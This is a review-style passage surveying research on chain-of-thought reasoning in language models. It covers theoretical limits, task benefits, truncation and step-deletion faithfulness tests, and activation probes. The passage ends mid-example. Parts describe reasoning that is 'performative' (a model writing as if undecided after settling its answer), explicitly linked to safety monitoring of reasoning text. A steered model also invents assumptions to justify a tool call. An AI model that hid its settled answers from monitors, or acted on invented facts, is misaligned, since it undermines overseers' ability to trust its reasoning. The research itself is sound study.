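A model that writes down the new order after each instruction only has to carry out one instruction at a time, however long the list is. A model that answers immediately has to get from the whole list to the final order within a fixed number of layers. It can work in parallel, merging instructions 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement while it merges 3 and 4, then merging the results. This handles 1,000 instructions in 10 rounds, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. But the number of rounds still grows with the list, so a long enough list will need more rounds than the model's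 layers can carry out. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no other method can keep the number of rounds fixed as the list grows.

By contrast, a model can in principle add up a list of numbers of any length and take the remainder after division by 7 using a fixed number of layers. The order of the numbers doesn't matter, so it can combine them all at once.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how much a model gains from different amounts of writing. For a problem of length n, and under the usual conjectures:

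- With no written steps, a model can solve only problems that suit highly parallel computation, such as the remainder problem. The cards are out of reach.
- With about log n steps, which is 10 steps when n is 1,000, it can do at most slightly more. Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify any specific problem that so few steps would help with.
- With about n steps, it can solve the card problem and any other that requires keeping track of a fixed number of possible states.
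- With a number of steps that grows as a power of n, such as n², it can solve all the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, and no others.

The last two results assume a slightly modified version of the usual architecture. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a similar result about circuits in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They showed that a model that writes T steps can carry out any computation that takes T logic gates, by writing the output of one gate per token.

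Li and colleagues also trained small models on these problems. On rearrangements of five items, most models that answered immediately were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing one of five. Models that wrote the intermediate orders solved the task. Their training data also contained more information, so Li and colleagues added a control in which a model learned to predict the same intermediate orders but couldn't write them down and read them back. It failed on the rearrangements. On the remainder problem, shallow models trained this way did well unless the list was long. These results are good evidence that the writing itself helped.

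The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results still place models without chain-of-thought in the same highly parallel class. But the theorems are of limited use for any particular question. They concern problems of unlimited length, and a model with dozens of layers may have room for the 10 rounds that 1,000 card instructions need. They also show only that suitable internal settings exist, and training may not find them. In the proofs, each token stores part of the computation, and the English that a real model writes may not work that way.

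### Which tasks lose the most

If written steps help mainly by adding serial computation, they should matter most for long calculations and least for recalling facts. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) found roughly this pattern in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, which tested 14 models on 20 datasets. Chain-of-thought helped a lot with mathematics and logic and much less with other tasks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, it made almost no difference unless the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign.

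Sprague and colleagues only asked models to answer without reasoning, so some may have written out reasoning anyway. Lei and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, still wrote out inferences for 60% of the MMLU questions in science and mathematics, but only 4% of those in the humanities. A similar pattern in Sprague and colleagues' study would lead it to underestimate the benefit of reasoning in the subjects where that benefit is largest.

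The pattern held up under a better test. On BIG-Bench Hard, Ariel and colleagues found that chain-of-thought helped symbolic tasks 14.5 points more than language tasks when compared with requested answers, and 18.2 points more when compared with forced answers. The table below gives the percentage of correct answers for models of very different ability, first with forced answers and then with chain-of-thought.

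| Questions | Median of the 29 open models | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Qwen4-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 26 → 92 | 69 → 97 | 90 → 96 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 22 → 77 | 57 → 97 | 84 → 99 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language) | 56 → 79 | 66 → 92 | 76 → 92 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 56 → 58 | 55 → 63 | 64 → 66 |

Qwen4-Max answered only 100 questions from each set, and only its answers in the required format counted, so its column is not strictly comparable with the others. But the differences are far too large to come from scoring alone. Without written reasoning, a typical model with up to 35 billion parameters loses most of its ability at school mathematics, while Qwen4-Max loses 6 points. In 2024 it was reasonable to say that models need written reasoning for mathematics. By late 2026 this depends on how hard the problems are for the particular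 model, and school problems are too easy to show much about the best models.

Frontier models still depend heavily on written reasoning for harder work. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Without written reasoning, the time horizon has been doubling about once a year. An earlier study of models that could reason in writing found that it doubled every 182 days. The two trends separate after GPT-4, and Redwood Research concludes that most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, because the earlier study used long software tasks and Redwood Research used question-and-answer benchmarks.

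### When written reasoning makes models worse

People sometimes do worse after putting something into words, as the witnesses who described a bank robber's face did. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used cases like this to predict where chain-of-thought would harm models. They picked six tasks on which deliberating or explaining makes people worse, and asked in each case whether the reason would also apply to a model. They expected harm in three of the six. GPT-4o attempted all of them:

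| Task | Harm expected? | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a string of letters fits a hidden grammar | Yes | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Recognizing a face among five | Yes | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Learning labels that have exceptions (passes needed) | Yes | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Spotting a logical inconsistency | No | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| Judging when water in a tilted glass reaches the rim | No | 38% | 40% |
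| Choosing the best of four apartments | No | 80% | 87% |

The inconsistency figures are for one of three sets of sentences, and the apartment figures are for the choices with the clearest winner.

In the grammar task, the model saw 15 strings that followed hidden rules and judged whether a new string followed them too. People can often do this without being able to state the rules, and some studies find that they get worse when they try to put the rules into words. Chain-of-thought lowered the accuracy of almost every model, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. Liu and colleagues emphasize a drop of 36.3 points, which compares two different models, GPT-4o without reasoning and the reasoning model o1-preview. But GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 62.5% when it reasoned about what seem to be the same questions, so the difference between the models isn't the main cause of the drop.

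All the faces in a set matched on seven features, such as hair colour and age group, so listing those features couldn't identify the right one. All six models that could read images did worse with reasoning, though two scored below the 20% expected from guessing, so their results are weak evidence. People may do worse after describing a face because the description interferes with their memory of it, but the models had every picture available throughout. The models may have compared their descriptions and neglected the pictures.

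The labelling task involved ten vehicles. One feature predicted the label correctly 80% of the time, and each vehicle had a unique colour. After the first pass, the correct labels were in the conversation, so a model could look up each vehicle's label by its colour. GPT-4o usually managed this by the second or third pass when it answered directly. With chain-of-thought, it kept getting about eight out of ten right, apparently because it continued to rely on the feature that was correct 80% of the time.

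These three results are also evidence that the text affects the answer, because text that played no part in producing the answer couldn't make it less accurate. Ariel and colleagues list Liu and colleagues' study among those that merely asked for a direct answer. If some of the models reasoned anyway, the study will have underestimated the harm from written reasoning.

Liu and colleagues' predictions for the other three tasks were less successful. In the preprint, they reported that reasoning left performance on these tasks the same or improved it. In the 2025 version, they call the effects mixed, with some negative. Claude 3 Opus, for example, got worse with reasoning at spotting inconsistencies in all three sets of sentences. Their explanation for this task also changed. In the preprint, they expected no harm because models without reasoning were barely better than chance, whereas in a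 poster they say that models have logical expertise which the human participants lacked. If either reason is acceptable, deciding whether a human weakness "applies to a model" leaves a lot of room for judgement.

Still, psychology seems to be a good guide to where chain-of-thought might do harm. Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 from Sprague and colleagues, and found that chain-of-thought did harm more often and more severely in their own set. The 50 results come from six tasks, so they are not independent and the p-values (0.00011 or less) overstate the certainty. The models are also from 2024, and current ones may not make the same mistakes.

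*Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) gives the grammar result some further support. In it, GPT-4o learned artificial grammars somewhat better than o3-mini, a reasoning model. But these are again different models, and the difference was not statistically significant on a later questionnaire about the rules.

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) tested the explanation behind the grammar result. If written reasoning disrupts what a model has learned from statistical patterns, it should also weaken stereotypes, which the model presumably learned from words that often occur together. They asked models to pair words about careers or families with a man's or a woman's name, and ran similar tests for 14 other stereotypes. A score of 1 meant that every pairing followed the stereotype, and 0 meant no bias. Reasoning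 lowered Claude Opus 4.1's score from 0.59 to 0.18, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1. Scores for Gemini and Llama hardly changed.

Apsel and Jones then used neutral words that tend to occur in good or bad contexts. "Cause", for instance, often comes before words like "damage". Reasoning did not reduce these associations, which is evidence against the idea that it disrupts statistical learning in general. More likely, some companies have trained their models to avoid social bias, and reasoning gives a model a chance to detect that a question involves it.

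More recent studies have found that reasoning can also hurt performance on other kinds of task. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended reasoning helped models work out what a speaker meant but made them worse at some trick questions about physics, where they sometimes abandoned a correct first answer. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), models that reasoned for longer about other people's beliefs were more often wrong. The length itself probably caused some of the errors, since limiting the number of reasoning tokens reduced the problem, though harder questions may also lead to longer reasoning. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), concludes that accuracy often rises as reasoning gets longer and then falls.

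### Training a model to work without the text

Forcing a model to answer without written reasoning, like articulatory suppression in people, suddenly takes away a method it relies on. Researchers have to train the model to work without that reasoning to find out whether it could.

Deng and colleagues (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, trained models to answer without written reasoning by removing it gradually. They first trained a model on problems with full working, such as the partial products in a long multiplication. They then repeatedly deleted some of the working and trained the model further, until it went straight from the question to the answer. GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers this way with up to 99% accuracy. When trained only on questions and answers, it couldn't multiply numbers longer than four digits.

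In both cases the finished model has the same layers and writes nothing before its answer. Deng and colleagues explain the difference by saying that written steps both show the model how to solve the problem during training and give it space to work through the problem when it answers. GPT-2 Small needed the steps to learn multiplication but not to do it afterwards. In an earlier method, *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), a model learned to reproduce the internal states of another model that wrote out its steps. That paper compares the resulting model to people who have mastered something and no longer need to reason it through.

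These results are consistent with the theorems, because a fixed number of layers can solve multiplication in parallel. They also show that a low score without written reasoning is weak evidence that a task strictly requires it.

*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that a version of this training works on the simple problem of deciding whether the number of 1s among certain digits is odd. For eight digits, the full working has seven results: four for pairs of digits, two for groups of four, and one for all eight. The training replaces the results with zeros, one level at a time, until only the final result is left. Because the zeros keep the text the same length, the model can still use those positions to calculate. The proof therefore doesn't quite cover a model that answers immediately.

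Another approach removes the words but keeps the repeated forward passes. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, fed the top layer's output back in as the next input without first reducing it to a token. During training, their method, Coconut, replaces written steps a few at a time with these internal states. It did better than written reasoning on some logic problems that require searching many possibilities. Hao and colleagues think this is because one internal state can represent several possible next steps, whereas a written step commits the model to one.

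Coconut shows that a model can reason in several steps without words, but not that it can skip the steps. The model's internal states still pass results from one forward pass to the next, as written tokens do.

Later methods vary what the model reads back in. CODI, which *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares with Coconut, trains a model to match the internal states of a version that reasons in words. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes two more methods, SoftCoT and SoftThinking. In SoftCoT, a small assistant model supplies the internal states and the main model stays unchanged. SoftThinking feeds in a weighted mixture of the possible next tokens instead of a single chosen one. The comparison of CODI and Coconut used models with at most about 4 billion parameters, and Deng and colleagues' best result was on multiplication alone. It is still an open question how much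 of a frontier model's written reasoning could be replaced by this kind of training.

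## Is the answer settled before the written reasoning ends?

Forcing a model to answer before it has written anything shows what it can do with the question alone. Truncation extends this test by cutting the model's reasoning off at some point and forcing an answer from the part already written. If the model gives the same answer after a third of its reasoning as after all of it, the other two thirds may have had no effect on the answer.

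### How truncation works

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a model on questions like this one: 30% of Huhulians own at least one TV, and 24% of those own at least four. What percentage of all Huhulians own at least four? The five options include 24% and the right answer, 7.2%. The model wrote that it needed 24% of 30%, worked out 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072, and chose 7.2%. Truncation then goes as follows:

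1. Split the reasoning into sentences.
2. Keep only the first few sentences, starting with none, and make the model answer.
3. Check whether this answer matches the one it gave after the full reasoning.
4. Repeat this for every possible cut and for many questions, and plot the share of matching answers against the share of the reasoning kept.

With no reasoning, a model might pick 24% because that number is in the question, and switch to 7.2% only once the text contains the multiplication. Here is an invented curve for 100 such questions, each with four sentences of reasoning:

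| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that match the final one | 40% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |

Lanham and colleagues summarize the curve by the area above it. In this example, the four segments of the curve have average heights of 45%, 60%, 80% and 95%. The area under the curve is their mean, 0.70, so the area above it is 0.30. A score of 0 would mean that no cut changed an answer. The score can't approach 1 on multiple-choice questions, because guesses sometimes match the original answer. With five options and four sentences, a model that could only guess until the last sentence would score about 0.70.

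### The four tests of 2023

Lanham and colleagues used an Anthropic model with 175 billion parameters, whose written reasoning averaged four sentences. They tried truncating the reasoning and changing it in three other ways. The table gives the area over the curve for truncation and for inserted mistakes, along with the model's accuracy.

| Questions | Truncation | Inserted mistake | Accuracy without → with reasoning |
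|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% → 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% → 43% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% → 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% → 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% → 63% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% → 84% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% → 90% |
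| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% → 96% |

Reasoning changed more than 60% of the answers in algebra but fewer than 10% in school science. A low rate of change was almost inevitable on the easiest questions. If a model is right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning, its two sets of answers must agree on at least 92% of the questions, regardless of what the written reasoning contributes.

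The LogiQA result is more surprising because reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet truncating it affected the answers more than on any other set except algebra. The reasoning must have changed about as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake by having another model rewrite one sentence with an error in it, then letting the original model continue from there. In the TV example, the error changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%. The eight sets of questions ranked in nearly the same order as with truncation.

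They also tested whether the exact wording carries information that a reader can't see. Another model paraphrased the beginning of the reasoning without seeing the question, and the original model continued from the paraphrase. Its accuracy hardly changed. They didn't paraphrase the whole text, because its last sentences almost always state the answer. Finally, they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which didn't improve accuracy on any set. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, have since found that such filler helps several newer models.

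Larger models seemed to depend less on the written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes only by removing all the reasoning, not part of it. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems, answers changed less often with larger models and with easier sums. Lanham and colleagues suggest that very small models can't yet use written reasoning and that very capable ones often don't need it.

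Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found similar trends in some open models, but also a flaw in the measure. Weak models often choose one letter, such as A, regardless of the question, so their answers match with and without reasoning even if they cannot solve the problem. Bentham and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the share of matching answers by how often a model chose the same letter after they shuffled the options. The corrected score closely followed accuracy, with an R² of 0.74, where 1 is a perfect linear fit. This would be expected if accurate models give the same answer with and without reasoning mainly because they are right both times. The effect of size may therefore reflect how easy the questions were for each model more than how it used its written reasoning.

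### What has changed with reasoning models

Reasoning models write far more than four sentences, so there is more text to cut. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made four Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B answer after every sentence of their reasoning. They ran GPT-OSS-20B at two levels of reasoning effort, and the ranges below cover all six set-ups.

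| Task | Answer never changed | Share of reasoning after the last change |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 87–99% | 24–53% |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% | 16–65% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 50–68% | 35–47% |
| Maths problems with a numerical answer | 8–31% | 25–51% |

The last column must leave out cases in which the answer never changed. If it included them and counted all their reasoning as coming after the decision, the figures for choosing a tool would be close to 100%.

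Datta and colleagues emphasize that Qwen3-4B's answer changed on only 32% of questions. That average depends heavily on the mix of tasks, because the model changed its answer at least once on 81% of the maths problems but on only 2% of the tool choices. Their title fits tool choice much better than maths. Even in maths, though, much of the reasoning came after the last change. On three harder sets, which included competition maths from 2026, 32% to 67% of the reasoning came after that point.

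Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, found much the same with Qwen3.5-9B, which wrote about 16,000 tokens of reasoning per problem on a hard set and 11,000 on a mixed one. Lorup forced an answer every 2,048 tokens and called the answer fixed from the point after which every forced answer matched the final one. On the hard set, 54% of the reasoning came after that point, and on the mixed set 64%. The model rarely stated its answer this early, and only 5–11% of the reasoning came after an explicit statement such as "the answer is".

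Reasoning models working on harder problems tend to reach their answer partway through the text and then keep writing, whereas the 2023 model often had its answer before the first sentence. Experiments that corrupt the text give roughly similar results. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) cites work by Ye and colleagues in which corrupted steps stopped having an effect 70–85% of the way through.

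Estimates of how much reasoning is redundant depend on how redundancy is defined. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) uses the shortest opening of the reasoning after which the model, forced to answer, is correct. This can count lucky guesses. If a model guessed independently among four options at ten cuts, it would be right at least once 94% of the time. Real guesses are not independent, so the error is smaller. Lorup's definition avoids the problem by requiring all the later answers to agree. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* also repeats the test with GPT-4o mini, a model without reasoning training, giving the answers. This is useful because an outside model has only the question and the written reasoning to go on, not the activations that the original model built up while writing.

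Truncation also fails as a test if the model continues to reason after the cut. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) reports that models keep most of their accuracy with only the first quarter of their reasoning, and correct some of their wrong answers. The experimenters cut the text and added a sentence beginning "Wait, I have enough information to get the final answer". But token use reportedly fell only "to about 75% of the original". If that is right, the models wrote new text about half as long as the original after the cut, and presumably did some of the missing reasoning there. The phrase may be a slip for a fall *of* 75%, which would mean they wrote little or nothing more. Lorup's forced answers took about 48 tokens each, which leaves much less room for further reasoning.

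### Early answers that later text overturns

The point at which an answer becomes fixed is visible only in hindsight, because during the reasoning a model that has settled on the right answer looks the same as one that is about to change its answer.

Lorup tested this by stopping Qwen3.5-9B as soon as three forced answers in a row agreed. Accuracy fell from 73.2% to 64.0% on the hard set, a net loss of about 117 problems out of 1,276, and by 2.4 points on the mixed set. Agreement therefore did not reliably show that the model had finished working, and the text after the three matching answers helped it solve many problems.

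Some of this later text checks the answer. Suppose a model's first guess is 7.2%, and it then writes out the multiplication, which confirms the guess. Under truncation, the multiplication would appear redundant because the answer never changed. But if the first guess had been 24%, the same multiplication would have corrected it. Similarly, a person who checks a restaurant bill and finds it right hasn't changed the total, but their arithmetic could have changed what they paid.

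The last part of the written reasoning often seems dispensable. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) divides the reasoning at points where the model is very unsure of its next token. Removing the last segment cut the number of tokens by 26.8% and lowered accuracy only from 92.8% to 92.6%.

Lorup also trained Qwen3.5-9B on the shortest of its own correct solutions, which is a fairer test than suddenly cutting off its reasoning. The resulting model, Concise-9B, used about two thirds as many tokens on 8,983 new problems, and its accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original's. On the two sets where he tracked the answers, 86% of the reasoning it dropped had come after the answer was settled. So a model can learn to do without much of that text, but with some loss of accuracy on hard problems. When both models could write up to 80,000 tokens, Concise-9B solved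 25 fewer of the 1,276 hard problems than the original, mostly in competition maths.

None of this shows that the text written before the answer was fixed didn't help. A cut near the end of a model's reasoning comes too late to test the earlier words, just as blocking people's speech only after they had started building the birdhouse would come too late to test whether their earlier speech helped.

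### Reading the answer from activations

Forcing an answer interrupts the model. Researchers can instead use a probe, a small program trained to predict the model's final answer from its activations while it reasons normally.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B: a probe, forcing the model to answer by choosing a letter, and a monitor, another language model that read only the reasoning so far. The questions all had four options and came from MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

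On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer well from the beginning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started close to chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the probe's accuracy and the monitor's rose as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, a weaker contrast between the easier MMLU questions and the harder GPQA-Diamond ones. For smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the final answer was generally harder to predict at the start, even on MMLU. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, predictions began near chance.

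Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident but keeps writing as if it weren't. DeepSeek-R1 was given a multiple-choice question about what people meant by the term "New World Order". It wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe assigned more than 90% probability to the same option throughout.

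The gap between the probe and the monitor comes partly from their instructions. The monitor was told not to solve the question itself and to abstain unless the text leaned towards an option, whereas the probe always had to name one. The gap therefore measures how long the model takes to reveal an answer in writing. That matters a great deal for safety monitoring, but a model can use text that doesn't yet reveal its answer.

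The probe can also be confident early on in an answer that the model later abandons. In another example, DeepSeek-R1 had to give the output of a line of code in Python 3. After the model had considered each option, the probe was about 90% confident in the answer that would be right in Python 2. At the 38th step, the model wrote about the difference between the two versions, and both its text and the probe's prediction switched. Overall, backtracking and sudden realizations were about half as frequent per step when the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish. This suggests that phrases such as "wait" often reflect uncertainty, though Boppana and colleagues found that these phrases did not consistently come before or after shifts in the probe's prediction.

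The probe might be working out the answers itself. As a control, Boppana and colleagues trained an identical probe on random labels, and it scored 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. This control is weak because even a powerful probe trained on random labels can't predict new ones. It is more reassuring that the forced answers showed the same pattern and that the probe trained on MMLU also worked on GPQA-Diamond without further training, though less well.

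### Decisions before the first word

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for decisions even earlier. Two models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, had to decide whether to use a software tool, such as a weather service, to respond to a request. The researchers trained a probe on the activations just before the first token of reasoning. Given one case that ended in a tool call and one that didn't, the probe correctly identified the tool call more than 90% of the time, for both models and both sets of requests.

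The prediction became less reliable about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then recovered to nearly perfect by the end. The first and last predictions agreed in more than 80% of cases. With only two options, the model could still have changed its choice in a fair number of cases.

A probe could also score well by detecting how well the request fits the available tools, even if the model had not yet decided anything. If someone asks for the weather and a weather tool is available, almost any representation of the request will predict a tool call. Some requests in one of the sets came with no tools at all. Tool choice was also the task on which Datta and colleagues found the fewest changes, so it is a favourable case for finding early decisions.

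A model doesn't necessarily use the information that can be read from its activations. Baherwani and colleagues make this point about their own probes, which could partly predict the right answer from a model's activations over filler tokens. Esakkiraja and colleagues tested for use by changing the activations. They took the average activations before tool calls, subtracted the average before other responses, and added or subtracted a multiple of the difference while the model ran. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the set of requests and whether the difference was added or subtracted. A similar intervention with an unrelated direction reversed none.

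In one case, a user said "play baby Shark" and the only tool available was a volume control. Qwen3-4B normally replied that it couldn't play the song, but when pushed towards using a tool, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two language models judged the decisions in the same set that Qwen3-4B switched from not using a tool to using one. They agreed on 58, and classed 53 of those as relying on invented facts or assumptions.

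These results show that the direction affects the decision, but not that the model decides before it reasons. Esakkiraja and colleagues applied the push the whole time the model was writing, so the push could have affected the reasoning, the final choice or both. One comparison suggests that the written reasoning influenced the decision. On the set that included the song request, the strongest push towards a tool reversed 62% of Qwen3-4B's decisions when it reasoned first, but only 29% when it answered directly. If the reasoning had no effect on the decision, it should not have made the model so much easier to push. Applying the push only before the first token would better test whether early activations determine the decision.

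### Does reasoning use the same concepts as a direct answer?

If a model can often give the same answer with and without reasoning, it may be reaching that answer in the same way both times. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognizable concept, such as Chinese place names.

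They ran five models with between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters on maths, logic and science questions, once with a direct answer and once after reasoning. At the point where the model was about to answer, they recorded which concepts were active in both runs. They then removed these shared concepts from the direct run and measured the effect:

Δp = probability of the answer − probability of the answer without the shared concepts

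Removing the shared concepts substantially lowered the probability of the answer, while removing equally many other active concepts had almost no effect. The shared concepts also mattered in the run with reasoning. But the amount of overlap poorly predicted the size of the effect. Cases with above-average overlap had an above-average effect 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The important concepts didn't always appear in the written reasoning.

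Wang and colleagues treat a large Δp as a sign of faithful reasoning because it means that the run with reasoning draws on concepts that support the direct answer. That is reasonable if "faithful" means consistent with how the model answers directly, but Δp is a poor measure of whether the written reasoning affects the answer. If the reasoning had no effect, the model would answer from the question alone in both runs, so it would probably activate much the same concepts each time and get a high score.

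Wang and colleagues also found that concepts active only after reasoning added almost nothing to the answer's probability. But they included only questions on which the model gave the same answer before and after reasoning, so that gains in accuracy wouldn't confuse the comparison. New concepts are most likely to matter on the questions they left out, where reasoning changed the answer, so the finding doesn't show that the text contributes nothing new.

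## Does removing or corrupting a step change the answer?

Truncation removes everything after a certain point, so it can't show which of the earlier steps mattered. To find out, researchers remove or alter one step, leave the others in place, and check whether the answer changes. The results vary widely. Basu and Chakraborty report that on school maths problems, removing a step changes the answer more than 90% of the time for two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but about 1% of the time for Kimi-K2.5.

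### Two measures and a score

Basu and Chakraborty told 16 models to think step by step and split each reply into sentences, counting each sentence as a step. They then measured two things:

- Step necessity: they deleted one step, showed the model the others and asked for the answer again. Necessity is the share of steps whose removal changes the answer.
- Step sufficiency: they showed the model one step without the others. Sufficiency is the share of steps that bring back the original answer by themselves.

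They combine the two into a score:

score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

In the paper's example, a model writes six sentences about a film review. Removing either of two sentences flips the verdict, so necessity is 2/6, or 0.33. One sentence is enough by itself, so sufficiency is 1/6, or 0.17. The score is 2/6 × (1 − 1/6), or 0.28. A score near 1 would mean the model needs every step and no step is enough alone, as in a long calculation where each line uses the one before.

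The six tasks were judging whether film reviews are positive or negative, school maths, sorting news by topic, medical exam questions, common sense and science. Here are some of the results for the first two, in percent:

| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Maths: necessity | Maths: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 87.5 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled, 32B | 39.8 | 44.3 | 91.3 | 5.7 |
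| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1 | 60.7 | 28.4 | 70.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5 | 79.5 | 1.4 | 90.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 91.4 | 4.8 | 88.7 |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 1.4 | 96.8 | 15.7 | 83.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 8.8 | 80.3 |

OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 74–88% on five of the six tasks and 24% on the medical questions.

Basu and Chakraborty also compared each model's accuracy with its accuracy when they requested only the answer. They use this difference, together with necessity, to define three classes:

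- Genuine reasoning: writing adds more than 20 points of accuracy, and more than 20% of steps are necessary.
- Scaffolding: writing adds more than 20 points, but at most 20% of steps are necessary. Kimi-K2.5 gained 94 points in maths from text in which about 1% of single steps were necessary.
- Decoration: writing adds at most 20 points, and at most 20% of steps are necessary. They put GPT-5.4's text about film reviews here.

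They conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes the difference, but the evidence is weak. The DeepSeek models they tested learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, which is a different kind of training. Grok-4's developer hasn't disclosed how it trained the reasoning mode, so they inferred from the mode's behavior that it lacked this reinforcement learning, which makes the argument circular.

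### Which text did they remove?

OpenAI doesn't show users o4-mini's reasoning, so the sentences Basu and Chakraborty deleted from the model's replies came from the explanation it gives after it has finished reasoning. The model could also reason again each time they asked for a new answer. The same goes for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 88% therefore doesn't measure how much o4-mini depends on what it writes before answering.

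When o4-mini saw a film review and one sentence of its own explanation, it gave its original verdict only 1.6% of the time. Judging a short review is easy, the prompt contained the review in every test, and a coin toss would match the original verdict half the time. Either the model almost always reversed itself or, much more likely, most of its replies contained no verdict that the scoring program could read, and the program counted these as changed answers. A content filter may have blocked some replies. Basu and Chakraborty ran o4-mini through Microsoft's Azure service, and in another test they avoided film reviews because of its filter. Hidden reasoning can also use up a reply's token limit before the model writes anything.

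Unreadable answers raise necessity and lower sufficiency, which makes a model look like a genuine reasoner. Basu and Chakraborty found an error with a similar effect. Their program had misread Claude Opus's wordy replies about news topics. Fixing it raised the model's measured accuracy from 27% to 86% and lowered its necessity from 73% to 3.5%.

Some of the remaining results look like the uncorrected ones. On the medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 42% accuracy and 65% necessity. Basu and Chakraborty say the model really did reach wrong conclusions. But Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave the same model 100 questions from the same set, and it got 89% right.

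Kimi-K2.5's 94-point gain has a similar problem. The model got 96% of the maths problems right with written reasoning and 2% when asked for only the answer. On film reviews, its answers without reasoning were right 3% of the time, although guessing would be right about half the time. Basu and Chakraborty tried three wordings of the request, got 0% each time, and concluded that format wasn't the cause. But rewording the request doesn't help if the reply is empty or cut off.

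Their own sufficiency test is evidence against their conclusion. When Kimi-K2.5 saw a maths problem with a single sentence of its earlier reasoning, it gave its original answer 91% of the time. Unless nearly every sentence gives the answer away, the model can solve these problems with hardly any text. The 2% baseline is also far below the median of 26% for forced answers in Ariel and colleagues' tests, although most of the models in those tests were much smaller. Without a believable baseline, we can't tell whether Kimi-K2.5's written reasoning helps it reach its answers.

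The low necessity figures have a different weakness. A reply normally ends by stating the answer. In one of Basu and Chakraborty's medical examples, the eleventh and last step names the diagnosis and gives its letter. The model can still copy that letter when any of the other ten steps is deleted, and Basu and Chakraborty don't mention removing sentences that state the answer.

### When two steps state the same result

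Even a perfectly run deletion test can miss a step that matters. Take the shop that has 47 boxes of 38 pens and sells 259 pens, and suppose a model has written this:

1. 47 × 38 = 1,786.
2. So the shop starts with 1,786 pens.
3. It then sells 259 of them.

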